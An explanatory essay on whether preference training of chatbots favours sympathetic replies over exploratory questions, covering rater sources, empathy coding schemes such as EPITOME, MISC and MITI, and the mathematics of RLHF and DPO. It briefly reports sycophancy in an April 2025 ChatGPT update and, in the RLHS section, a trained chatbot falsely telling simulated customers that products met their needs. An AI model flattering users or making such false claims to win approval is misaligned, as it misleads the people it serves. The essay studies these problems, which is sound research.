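# Does preference training reward sounding caring over understanding the user's situation?

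## The question and the ideas it rests on

Preference training is a stage in building chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Once a language model can produce fluent text, its developers collect judgments about which of two replies is better and train the model to produce replies more like the preferred ones. This shapes a chatbot's manner, which matters more as people bring chatbots their private troubles. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that one of its biggest lessons was that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". One worry is that someone judging two replies to an unhappy message may pick the one that sounds kinder, when the person who wrote the message would have gained more from a reply that asked what was going on.

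Suppose a user writes that they are sad because their friends at work are upset with them for leaving for a new job. A chatbot might answer with an emotional reaction, which is a statement of warmth, concern or sympathy, such as "I'm so sorry you're going through this. I'm here for you." It might instead answer with a reflection, which restates what the person said or meant so that they can confirm, correct or add to it, such as "You're moving on to something new, and it hurts that people you're close to are taking it badly." Or it might ask an exploratory question to learn more about the person's feelings, circumstances or aims, such as "Are you happy about the new position?"

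The message is slightly reworded from a collection of online support conversations between crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks over the internet. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) gave such conversations to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, and compared its next message with the human supporter's. In this conversation, the supporter wrote "Ah, that can be awkward" and then asked the question about the new position. GPT-3.5 wrote "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and then offered reassurance.

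Sympathy, though neither false nor unkind, tells the chatbot nothing new unless the user volunteers more. The question might reveal that the person dreads the new job, or that they took it to get away from one of these friends, and each would call for a quite different reply. The reflection adds no facts by itself, but if it is wrong, the user can correct it.

### How preference training works

A chatbot starts as a base model, a network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict the next word. A base model continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer the person who wrote it. Lambert (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) describes a Llama base model from Meta that was given the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet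 gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the word-prediction training on examples of an assistant answering well. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) hired contractors to write such answers and fine-tuned on about 13,000 prompts.

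Next, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine replies to a single prompt, which gave a preference for every possible pair. The team used these preferences to train a reward model, a language model modified to output one number for any prompt and reply. The difference between two replies' numbers predicts how likely a rater is to prefer one to the other. The chatbot model then generated replies to a further set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the chatbot model towards high-scoring replies, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. *Agentic Large Language Models*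 (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes both methods as still standard, alongside a variant in which a stronger model supplies the preferences.

The training signal is relative, because a rater picks the better of the replies on the screen, and, as Lambert points out, these may all be right or all be wrong. If every reply to the message about the new job offers sympathy and none asks anything, the rater's choice gives no direct information about questions. The choice also applies to the whole reply. When a reply containing a kind phrase, a question and some advice beats another, nobody records which part made the difference, so the reward model has to learn from many thousands of pairs which features tend to go with winning.

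Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The "warmer, more supportive" of two sample replies opens by calling the situation stressful and the reaction normal, then recommends one quick practice run and some rest. It contains no questions, although someone who has not written the slides needs different advice from someone who has rehearsed all week. Lambert invented the pair to show a difference in tone, so it is not evidence of what raters choose, but it does show how easily "warmer" comes to mean sympathy followed by advice.

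Preference judgments are only one influence on how a chatbot behaves. OpenAI says the things it rewards include correctness, safety, agreement with its written policy and whether users like the reply. Developers can check answers in mathematics and code automatically, but they have no such check for whether a reply helped a sad person, so that judgment is left to raters.

### Who the raters are

Raters differ in how much they know about the person behind the message. The InstructGPT project's contractors, who numbered about 40, mostly judged replies to prompts that strangers had typed into OpenAI's test interface. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the user wanted, but acknowledge that a labeler who saw only the prompt could get this wrong. Such a rater cannot know whether the user with the new job dreads it, and never sees how that user would have answered the question. The contractors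 also had instructions to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, which probably removed some of the cases where asking was most obviously right. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts, compared with 45.6% for requests to generate text.

Anthropic collected its early data differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from it, making about four such choices in a typical conversation. These raters knew their own situation, and a worker who chose a reply that asked a question could go on to answer it. But they had to choose before answering, so they could only judge how useful the question seemed likely to be. The workers also didn't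 need to have anything at stake. They were paid to ask for help with writing, information or plans, and the researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" meant.

Ordinary users do have something at stake, and some chatbots ask them which of two replies they prefer or let them rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI added thumbs data as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable, and concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable replies. So the person who knows the situation best may not be the best judge of a reply to it. Lambert lists it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since a different judge might be less open to flattery. John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers, prompted the question.

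The rater is increasingly a language model. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI judgment less than a cent. An AI judge reads the prompt and the replies, often together with a set of written principles or a rubric, which is a checklist for grading the reply. Its only information about the user is what that text contains. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but biased. If so, one AI judge's slight bias towards warm wording would recur across an entire data set. A rubric could also push the judge the other way if it included an item for finding out what the user wants.

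### Kinds of empathy in writing

Researchers need definitions that trained readers can apply consistently before they can say that raters favour one sort of reply over another. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) contains a widely used set, called EPITOME. Sharma and colleagues worked with clinical psychologists to adapt older scales, made for face-to-face settings, to short written messages. The framework has three parts, which they illustrate with replies to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

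Emotional reactions express the warmth, compassion or concern that the supporter feels on reading the post. "Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction, while "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one because it names the feeling. Interpretations communicate an understanding, inferred from the post, of what the person feels or has been through. "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation, and "This must be terrifying" is a strong one. Explorations are attempts to learn about feelings and experiences that the post leaves out. "What happened?" is a weak exploration because it would fit almost any post, while "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong because it is specific. A reply that only gives advice or facts scores zero on all three.

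Interpretations are the awkward category for this question, because a high score shows that the writer claimed to understand but not whether they did. The reflection in the job example would count as an interpretation. GPT-3.5's line about understanding why the user felt down seems to count too, though it is closer to validation, which means telling a person that their feelings are understandable. (Validation differs from endorsement, which would mean agreeing that the friends are behaving unfairly.) Sharma and colleagues even count a supporter's account of their own anxiety attacks as a strong interpretation.

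Studies that look at one message at a time can easily miss explorations. In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) adapted EPITOME to judge which patients' questions call for empathy from a doctor. They kept emotional reactions and interpretations but dropped explorations, reasoning that probing belongs to longer exchanges and that a doctor must first decide whether any acknowledgment is due. That is reasonable for their purpose, but using the reduced scheme to grade chatbots would give them no credit for asking questions.

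Coders can judge from the text whether a reply sounds caring, but only the person who receives it can report whether they felt understood. Sharma and colleagues did not collect such reports, citing the ethical risks, and note that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy its reader perceives. Randhawa and colleagues cite research finding that the two often differ among doctors and patients. Having correct information about the person is different from both sounding caring and making them feel understood. If a user's friends are upset because they heard the user's news from the boss, a chatbot could write that it must hurt when friends cannot be happy for you, and the user could feel thoroughly understood. Advice on patching things up would then address the wrong problem. A brisk "How did they find out?" would have uncovered the real reason but might have felt cold.

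### Three claims to test

The worry about preference training combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

The claim is that raters prefer caring statements to questions. A fair test would hold length and quality constant and vary only whether the reply sympathises or asks a question. Without that control, a finding that questions lose is hard to interpret, because the winning reply may have won by giving advice. Shaikh and colleagues similarly suspect that people judging a single step of a conversation may simply share a preference for replies that address the prompt at once. If a rater marks down "Are you happy about the new position?" because it doesn't answer anything yet, that doesn't show a preference for sympathy.

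The claim about training is that a model learns this preference from raters. Testing it requires comparing the model's replies to the same messages before and after preference training, since a chatbot that seldom asks questions may have picked up the habit elsewhere, possibly from human writing. Sharma and colleagues had responses coded from two sites where untrained people write to one another. On TalkLife, a peer-support network, 48% of responses contained an emotional reaction and 27% an exploration; in mental-health forums on Reddit, the figures were 34% and 16%. Most of the emotional reactions were weak, however, and strong explorations outnumbered strong reactions on both sites. A model that had learned from such text could lean towards sympathy before any preference training.

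The claim about benefit is that finding out more would have helped the person more, and evidence about it has to come from the people who get the replies. The claim is surely true for some messages and false for others. Shaikh and colleagues describe a client who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, where a professional asks clarifying questions to assess the risk and failing to ask can lead to an unnecessary hospital stay. But someone who has already explained everything and wants a moment's comfort gains little from more questions, and Shaikh and colleagues also warn that a chatbot that asks many questions can intrude on privacy and draw out sensitive details. Where asking would not have helped, a rater who preferred the sympathetic reply chose well, so the training needs no correction.

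A reply can both express sympathy and ask a question, as the human supporter's did. EPITOME codes each mechanism separately, so a single message can score on all three. Shaikh and colleagues gave each message one primary label, so a reply that mixes sympathy with a question counts as one or the other. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change, emphasises both follow-up questions and acknowledgment. A reply can go wrong by offering only sympathy and reassurance, or by asking its question too late. "I'm sorry, that sounds hard. Are you happy about the new position?" lets the user answer before any advice is given, whereas the same question after four paragraphs on how to keep friends after a job change comes too late to shape that advice.

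## Why judging one reply at a time may undervalue questions

When a rater compares "Are you happy about the new position?" with a paragraph of advice on keeping friends after a job change, they can read the advice in full. The value of the question depends on how the user answers and what the chatbot does with the answer, but in most preference data the rater chooses before either has happened. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculated that this is why chatbots so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request and go ahead. Raters who see a single turn, they wrote, may favour "complete but presumptuous answers". Their own work concerned factual questions, such as one that depends on which sport the user means by "football", so applying the idea to someone who is upset requires further reasoning.

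### A worked example

Suppose the friends of the user with the new job could be upset for one of two reasons. There is a 0.6 probability that they will just miss the user, and a 0.4 probability that they are hurt because they heard the news from the boss. Planning a regular lunch would help in the first case, while the second calls for an apology. Let advice be worth 10 if it fits the case and 0 if it doesn't, and subtract 1 for the user's time and effort if there is an extra turn.

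A chatbot that guesses the more likely reason scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. One that asks how the friends found out and then gives the right advice scores 10 − 1 = 9.

A rater who sees only the first turn finds no advice in the question and gives it 0. If the rater shares the chatbot's assumption, they will also overrate the guess, giving the lunch plan the full 10 because it seems to fit. The guess then wins, although asking would have served the user better.

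Asking would gain nothing if the chatbot were already 90% sure of the reason, because guessing would also earn 9. The question has to help the chatbot tell the two situations apart, which "How does that make you feel?" might not do. If asking led to fitting advice only 70% of the time, it would earn 7 − 1 = 6, the same as guessing in the original example.

So far the question has scored lower than advice, but the worry is about caring statements. "I'm so sorry you're going through this" contains no advice either, but any comfort it gives is immediate, and a rater can imagine feeling it. If that comfort is worth 2, sympathy also scores higher than the question on the first turn. The argument therefore predicts that exploratory questions will score lower than both sympathy and advice, but not which of those two will score higher. A reflection falls in between because it can sound understanding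 immediately, but the user can correct it only later.

Collecting judgments throughout a conversation doesn't fix this alone. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged every turn, but if a worker answered the assistant's question and then loved the advice that followed, the advice got the credit. This is a credit-assignment problem, meaning it is hard to work out which earlier step deserves credit for a later success. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, describe it in emotional support, where a supporter's strategy may take several turns to have an effect. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, point out more generally that picking the highest-scoring reply at each turn need not produce the conversation that best meets the user's goal. They and others have tried rewards computed over later turns instead.

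### How a small preference can become a strong habit

The mathematics of preference training suggests that undervaluing questions slightly could do harm even if raters still chose them fairly often. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, sets out the two formulas needed to see why.

The Bradley–Terry model links the scores of two replies to the chance that a rater prefers one of them:

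P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards, or scores, of replies a and b, and exp is the exponential function. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. If 60% of raters prefer the sympathetic reply over the question, the sympathetic reply's score is higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.405.

Training then weighs the reward against the penalty for moving away from the starting point, or reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for the same replies diverge. A number called beta sets how heavily the distance counts against the reward. The best possible solution makes

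probability of a reply ∝ reference probability × exp(r / beta)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". DPO aims at the same solution.

If the reference model is equally likely to sympathise or to ask, then with beta at 0.1, the reward gap of 0.405 makes sympathy exp(4.05), or about 58, times as likely as the question, a split of about 98 to 2. Even a 52% win rate would produce a split of about 69 to 31. At a beta of 1, the trained model would match the raters' 60 to 40 split, but *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. In the paper's example, a reply that 80% of raters prefer ends up with a probability of 99.9999%.

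Some of this sharpening is useful. If the 40% who chose the question were careless, training has removed an error. Slocum and colleagues also note that some overweighting of the majority can cancel out noise in the data. But perhaps 40% of the people who send such a message would be better off with a question. Unless something in their messages sets them apart, they would get one only about 2% of the time.

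The result also depends on how often the reference model asked questions, because the formula multiplies the reference probabilities. If the reference model asked a question only 5% of the time, the same 60% preference for sympathy would reduce that to about one reply in 1,100. An even split would require a reference model that asked questions about 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which a very lopsided reference model leaves the minority reply with practically no chance. Its experiments found this collapse in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B.

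A real chatbot chooses among countless possible replies, some of which sympathise and ask at once. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens to a type of behaviour across all of them. Their subject is agreement with a user's false belief, but the algebra applies equally to asking questions. Under light training, the change in how often the model asks is roughly

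p × (1 − p) × (average reward with a question − average reward without) / beta

where p is how often the reference model asks. The sign depends on which group scores higher on average. The size depends partly on p, so a model that almost never asks has little left to lose, and would also be slow to gain if raters came to favour questions. Under heavier training, averages matter less, because a few replies with exceptionally high scores can dominate. If a warm reply with one well-aimed question scored far above everything else, training could make questions more common even though the average question scored badly.

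These formulas describe the theoretical optimum, which finite training need not reach. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derived the same kind of amplification and then measured how often trained models gave the preferred reply in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B, did so less than 60% of the time on common data sets. On one data set where the team could calculate the optimum, the models fell 19 to 59 percentage points short of it.

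Chen and colleagues also found that DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking of two replies. The figure of 98 to 2 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular chatbot, though it does show how strongly a modest preference can shift a model's replies. Because rankings rarely reverse, a model that already asked good questions would tend to keep asking them, but an existing lean towards sympathy would be difficult to train away.

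### Other routes to the same result

Raters may also undervalue questions because they often don't know the user's situation. *Context Does Matter* (2024) reports on annotators who judged replies from dialogue systems built for practical tasks. When the user had not fully stated a preference, annotators rated more replies as relevant if they saw only the current turn than if they also saw the earlier conversation. The paper attributes this to people's tendency to give the system the benefit of the doubt when they lack the information to judge. In emotional support, this could favour a reply that assumes too much, since a rater who doesn't know about the boss has no reason to object to the lunch plan. It could equally make a pointless question look reasonable.

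Raters may also have no settled view of what they are judging. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on decades of survey research showing that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever comes to mind. They list emotional support as a subject where this is likely. They also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A question that gathers information is not very informative or actionable until the user answers it, and raters who look for emotional support will be comparing it with replies that openly express sympathy.

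Raters are likely to think of whatever is easy to see in a reply. Anyone can spot "I'm so sorry", but checking whether a reply shows an understanding of the user's situation takes facts that the rater may not have. Reward models can make this worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that they rely too heavily on superficial features, and linked this to patterns in their training data. A stock expression of sympathy is an obvious candidate for such a feature. But a question mark is just as easy to detect, so a reward model could also learn a shallow preference for questions if the winning replies in its data happened to contain them. Relying on superficial features therefore strengthens whichever tendency is already in the data.

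Developers who use an AI judge can write a preference for sounding caring into its instructions. To train their emotional-support model, Zou and colleagues had a language model score each reply for empathy, information quality, natural wording and strategic effectiveness. Strategy counted double, so empathy made up a fifth of the total. These weights don't put sympathy above everything else, and a good question could earn points for strategy. But an instruction to reward empathy leaves open what counts as empathy, and EPITOME's three mechanisms show how much judges could differ. A judge that equates empathy with emotional reactions would mark down "How did they find out?", whereas one that counts explorations could mark it up. If a judge keeps rewarding the wrong thing at every turn, adding up scores from later turns won't correct the error.

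### Objections

People often anticipate the value of a question, contrary to the delayed-payoff argument's assumption that raters can't see past the first turn. A patient doesn't think less of a doctor for asking where it hurts before prescribing anything. The Bradley–Terry formula allows for this foresight, since a rater can choose a question because they expect it to lead to better advice, and the reward model will learn from that choice. In the worked example, a rater who correctly valued the guess at 6 would prefer the question as long as they credited it with more than 7 of the 10 points that the later advice would bring. So the argument holds only if raters substantially discount the later advice or overrate the guess.

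Some evidence from simulated shopping suggests that raters are unreliable at predicting outcomes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to advise simulated customers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger language model played the customers and rated the service. When it gave ratings straight after the conversation, training raised satisfaction but worsened the customers' actual outcomes, until on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the chatbot falsely claimed that two products met a customer's requirement for 8K resolution. When the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, both satisfaction and outcomes improved. The experiment didn't measure question-asking, and it involved false claims, which a sympathetic reply need not contain. Still, it illustrates how a reply can shape a rater's prediction of how things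 will turn out. A confident, soothing reply may make the problem seem closer to solved than it is.

People who have been through a whole exchange seem fairly happy to be asked questions. In *Is That Clear?*, by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before each recommendation. That group rated it higher for understanding what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and was more satisfied. Only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. They gave these ratings after seeing what the questions led to, which fits the idea that the timing of the judgment matters, but we can't tell from this how they would have rated a question before answering it.

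The same experiment suggests that a user's satisfaction doesn't prove that asking questions worked. Zheng and colleagues planted mistakes in two of every three recommendations, and each mistake broke a requirement that the participant could see. People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group, and spent less time checking. They were especially likely to miss a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. If someone in distress responds in the same way, a few good questions could make them more willing to accept poor advice. The experiment can't confirm this, because its tasks were practical and carried no personal consequences.

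Questions also have drawbacks that a one-point penalty for an extra turn may understate. For someone who is exhausted or ashamed, explaining the situation again could be the hardest part of the conversation, and Shaikh and colleagues' warning about drawing out sensitive details applies too. In the example, asking stops being worthwhile once the penalty reaches 4. Researchers who want models to ask more have also found drawbacks. Wu and colleagues found that a model told to ask questions sometimes did so when there was nothing to clear up. In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) found that training a model only on asking made it worse at answering. A rater who prefers a reply without a question may be weighing these drawbacks correctly.

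A more basic objection is that some people want only comfort. In the calculation, the question has value because the two situations call for different advice. If the same reply is best in both, asking uses up a turn and gains nothing. Someone who writes that their dog died this morning may want a few kind words whether the death was sudden or expected. The choice is harder when two people send nearly the same message and only one wants help with a decision. A chatbot can offer sympathy to both and ask a question that would tell them apart, such as whether they want to talk through what to do.

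Commercial incentives complicate the prediction further. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that judgments of single replies favour whatever seems supportive in the moment, and that usage-based pricing and customer-retention targets push the same way. They make a case for changing how developers train chatbots, but they don't measure how much either pressure contributes. They also overlook that commercial incentives could work against single-reply judgments. A question invites another message, so a company that rewarded continued use might get a chatbot that asks more often. Those questions need not be useful, because "Do you want to tell me more about that?" extends the conversation even if no possible answer would change the next reply. In the worked example, such a question would leave the user worse off by 1 with no gain, yet it would count as a success under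 a measure of continued use. Evidence on the questions commercial chatbots ask at the end of their replies is directly relevant here.

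## How counselling researchers code what a helper says

Counselling researchers have detailed manuals for coding what a helper says in a recorded session. Two come from motivational interviewing (MI), a method built on a client's own reasons for change. Both count questions and reflections separately.

### A code for every utterance

*Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, covers what both the helper and the client say. Coders go through each recording three times. First they listen without stopping and rate the whole session from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy and collaboration. Next they divide the talk into utterances, each a complete thought. On the last pass they give each utterance exactly one code.

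Coders classify every question as open or closed. A closed question asks for a yes or no, a number or a specific fact, while an open one lets the client answer as they like. Coders go by the wording, so "Could you tell me what you think about change?" is closed because a client could just answer yes, whereas "What do you think about change?" is open. "Are you happy about the new position?" is also closed. A closed question can still be the most important one to ask. "How did they find out?" is closed because it asks for a specific fact, but in the worked example the answer determined whether to plan a lunch or make an apology.

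A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said, and a complex reflection adds meaning or emphasis. If a client isn't sure they can finish treatment, "You're not confident that you can do it" is simple. "Committing to this program seems terrifying" is complex, because it names a feeling the client hasn't mentioned. A complex reflection is partly a guess, so the client may reject it. If the counsellor's voice rises at the end of a reflection, coders usually record it as a closed question, which suggests that a question mark could have the same effect in a written chat.

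A helper affirms by saying something favourable about the client, such as naming a strength or an effort. Support expresses sympathy, understanding or agreement. Houck and colleagues call support "a hug" and an affirmation "a pat on the back". The support code can include emotional reactions ("That must have been difficult"), validation ("I can see why you would feel that way") and endorsement ("You've got a point there"), so a study that relied on the MISC alone couldn't show whether raters were rewarding sympathy or agreement.

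Coders use separate codes for advice given with and without the client's permission. The client can give permission by asking for advice, for example, and softening the advice with "This may or may not work for you" also counts as permission. Only advice with permission is consistent with motivational interviewing (MI).

Coders also sort what the client says into three categories: change talk, which favours the change under discussion; sustain talk, which favours staying the same; and neutral talk. The codes are recorded in the order people spoke, so researchers can check what clients usually say right after a reflection or a question. A separate rating records how far the client explored their own feelings, values or problems at the most open point of the session. This rating is close to what matters here, because a high score requires the client to volunteer more than the counsellor directly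 asked for.

### A shorter instrument with thresholds

The MISC has more than 30 variables, which makes it slow and expensive to use. According to *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills*, the simpler Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, was developed because of that problem. MITI coders record only what the counsellor does. In *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2015) recommend coding a random 20-minute segment of a session. Coders count ten behaviours and give four ratings from 1 to 5. Two ratings measure how far the counsellor encourages the client to talk in favour of change and how far the counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons against it. The other two measure empathy and partnership, which means sharing control of the conversation.

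Empathy in the MITI means understanding the client's point of view, or making an effort to. Moyers and colleagues tell coders not to confuse it with sympathy, warmth or support. Their examples of the lowest score include asking only information-seeking questions, and their examples of a 2 include offering reflections that often misinterpret the client. The top score requires the counsellor to grasp what the client means but hasn't said. Some validation counts, since the examples of a 4 include telling a client that their concerns are normal. But the tally has no code for statements of support, so a MITI coder would leave out "I know it's really hard to stop smoking", which a MISC coder would probably mark as support.

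The manual suggests these thresholds for a counsellor's competence:

| Summary score | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Average of partnership and empathy | 3.5 | 4 |
| Average of the two ratings about change | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections as a share of all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections to questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |

It isn't entirely clear how much evidence supports these thresholds. Moyers and colleagues say that the thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack validity data, but elsewhere in the manual they say there is enough evidence to keep the ones for reflections and questions. The thresholds are not easy to meet. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) coded 34 real sessions conducted by an addiction psychiatrist. The psychiatrist's reflections were complex 39% of the time, just below the threshold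 for "fair", and the psychiatrist made 1.2 reflections per question, just above the "fair" threshold for that measure.

The MITI also requires a change goal, such as drinking less, that coders know in advance. Moyers and colleagues consider the MITI of limited value when the client is trying to make a decision, or when the counsellor doesn't want to steer the client. Someone who is sad about their friends may have no change goal, and then the two ratings about change don't apply. Coders can still rate partnership and empathy, and count questions and reflections.

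### Coding the conversation about the new job

Suppose that the helper sends the user with the new job three messages. After the first, the user explains that the boss announced the news before they could. After the second, they write that they would like to apologise but that it might be awkward. Here is the helper's side, divided into utterances:

| Message | What the helper writes | MISC | MITI |
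|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I'm so sorry you're going through this. | Support | Not coded |
| 1 | You're leaving, and your friends are taking it badly. | Simple reflection | Simple reflection |
| 1 | How did they find out? | Closed question | Question |
| 2 | They heard it from your boss, and you feel you let them down. | Complex reflection | Complex reflection |
| 2 | What would you like to say to them? | Open question | Question |
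| 3 | It's thoughtful of you to want to put this right. | Affirmation | Affirmation |
| 3 | You could tell each of them privately that you're sorry. | Advice without permission | Persuasion |

The ratio of reflections to questions is 1:1 (two of each), which counts as fair. One of the two reflections is complex, and that 50% share counts as good. Under the MISC, one of the two questions is open.

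The MISC also has a score for consistency with MI. The support, the affirmation, the open question and both reflections count as consistent and the advice as inconsistent, so the score is 5/6, or 83%. The closed question isn't counted. The manual also has a narrower list of consistent behaviours that excludes questions and reflections, which would give 2/3, or 67%. If the helper had first asked whether the user wanted a suggestion, and the user had agreed, both scores would be 100%.

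With so few utterances, one judgment can change the result. Moyers and colleagues tell coders to ignore a reflection that merely leads into a question. A strict coder might ignore the reflection in the first message for this reason, which would lower the ratio to 1:2. This problem is likely to be common in written chats, where the user can't respond to a reflection before reading the question that follows it.

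Now suppose the helper had written only "I'm so sorry you're going through this. I can understand why you'd feel down. I'm here for you." A MISC coder would mark each sentence as support, making the reply 100% consistent with MI, while a MITI coder would record no behaviours. A study that reported only the consistency score could give a perfect score to a chatbot that never asked a question or reflected what the user said.

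### Why "more questions" is the wrong target

By the MITI's standard, a good counsellor makes two reflections for every question. Houck and colleagues say a high empathy rating requires skilful reflective listening, not just asking questions. Moyers and colleagues say many fact-finding questions can lower the partnership rating. So MI treats reflection as the main way to understand the client and show that understanding, and heavy questioning as weak practice.

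MITI coders record at most one question and one reflection per uninterrupted turn. A chatbot that asked an ordinary question in every message could therefore never achieve a ratio of reflections to questions above 1:1, which counts as fair but not good, however well it reflected. Asking four questions in one message would not lower the ratio further, because coders would count them as one.

If preference training does discourage exploration, rewarding models for asking questions would be a poor remedy, because a statement can also encourage exploration. "You feel you let them down" could prompt the user to explain why they hadn't told their friends sooner. It also shows what the helper has understood so far, unlike "How do you feel about that?"

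Still, the ratio would also be a poor target, because a chatbot could restate every message and learn very little, or keep offering complex reflections that were wrong. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, argue that such summary scores miss the timing and content of what a counsellor says. They built simulated smokers who disclose nothing new when asked for three or more types of information at once, and who end the conversation if the counsellor keeps pressing for next steps too early. These design choices are based on MI theory and aren't direct evidence of how real smokers behave. But timing clearly matters in a chat. The helper's first message may have only one sentence to reflect, so a question is easier to justify then than after the user has explained everything.

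### Five schemes side by side

Studies of chatbots often use other schemes, including EPITOME's three mechanisms and the grounding acts of Shaikh and colleagues. Two recent schemes are more detailed. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) labels individual phrases with ten tactics: emotional expression, empowerment, validation, information, paraphrasing, reappraisal, self-disclosure, advice, assistance and questioning. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole reply on nine dimensions in three groups: comforting the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's own view of it.

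| Scheme | What coders label | Sympathy and validation | Questions | Giving back what the person said | Agreeing with the person's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISC 2.5 | Each utterance | Support | Open question, closed question | Simple reflection, complex reflection | Support |
| EPITOME | Each message, on three mechanisms | Emotional reaction, interpretation | Exploration | Interpretation | No category |
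| Grounding acts | Each message, with one main label | No separate category | Clarifying question, follow-up question | Acknowledgment | No category |
| Ten tactics of Gueorguieva and colleagues | Each phrase | Emotional expression, validation | Questioning | Paraphrasing | No category |
| Nine dimensions of Chi and colleagues | Each reply | Emotional validation, calming, esteem support | No category | No category | Agreement about causes, agreement about other people's conduct |

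None of the nine dimensions covers questions, so a reply that said only "How did they find out?" would probably score zero on all of them. The scheme suits Chi and colleagues, who wanted to know whether replies reinforce a user's reading of events, but it can't show whether training makes a chatbot ask fewer questions.

However, it is the only one of the five that separates validating a feeling from endorsing a judgment. Gueorguieva and colleagues give "You're not overreacting" as an example of validation, which a user could easily take to mean that the friends are in the wrong. A study of what raters reward would benefit from combining this separation with the MISC's codes for questions and reflections. It would also need a code for advice, which only the MISC and the ten tactics have.

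The same sentence can get completely different codes in different schemes. A supporter's mention of going through something similar when they changed jobs is a strong interpretation in EPITOME, self-disclosure among the ten tactics, and giving information in the MISC, but it gets no code in the MITI. Totals for "empathy" from different schemes therefore can't be compared directly.

### How reliably people and models apply the codes

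Coders need a lot of training. *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* cites the manual for an earlier version of the MITI, which recommends more than 40 hours of initial training and probably weekly group sessions as well. Coders at the laboratory in *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils* had 120 hours of training.

In the study by Jha and colleagues, a psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist learned the MITI from the manual and 20 example transcripts, practised on three sets of ten, and then coded 100 more. Their agreement was good to excellent except on rarer codes such as seeking collaboration, which includes asking permission to give advice.

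Common measures of agreement between coders become unstable when a behaviour is rare, because almost every answer is "absent". Chi and colleagues deal with this by having coders decide whether a behaviour is present before they rate its strength from 1 to 4. Separating the two steps also shows whether two coders disagree about a behaviour's strength or one of them missed it.

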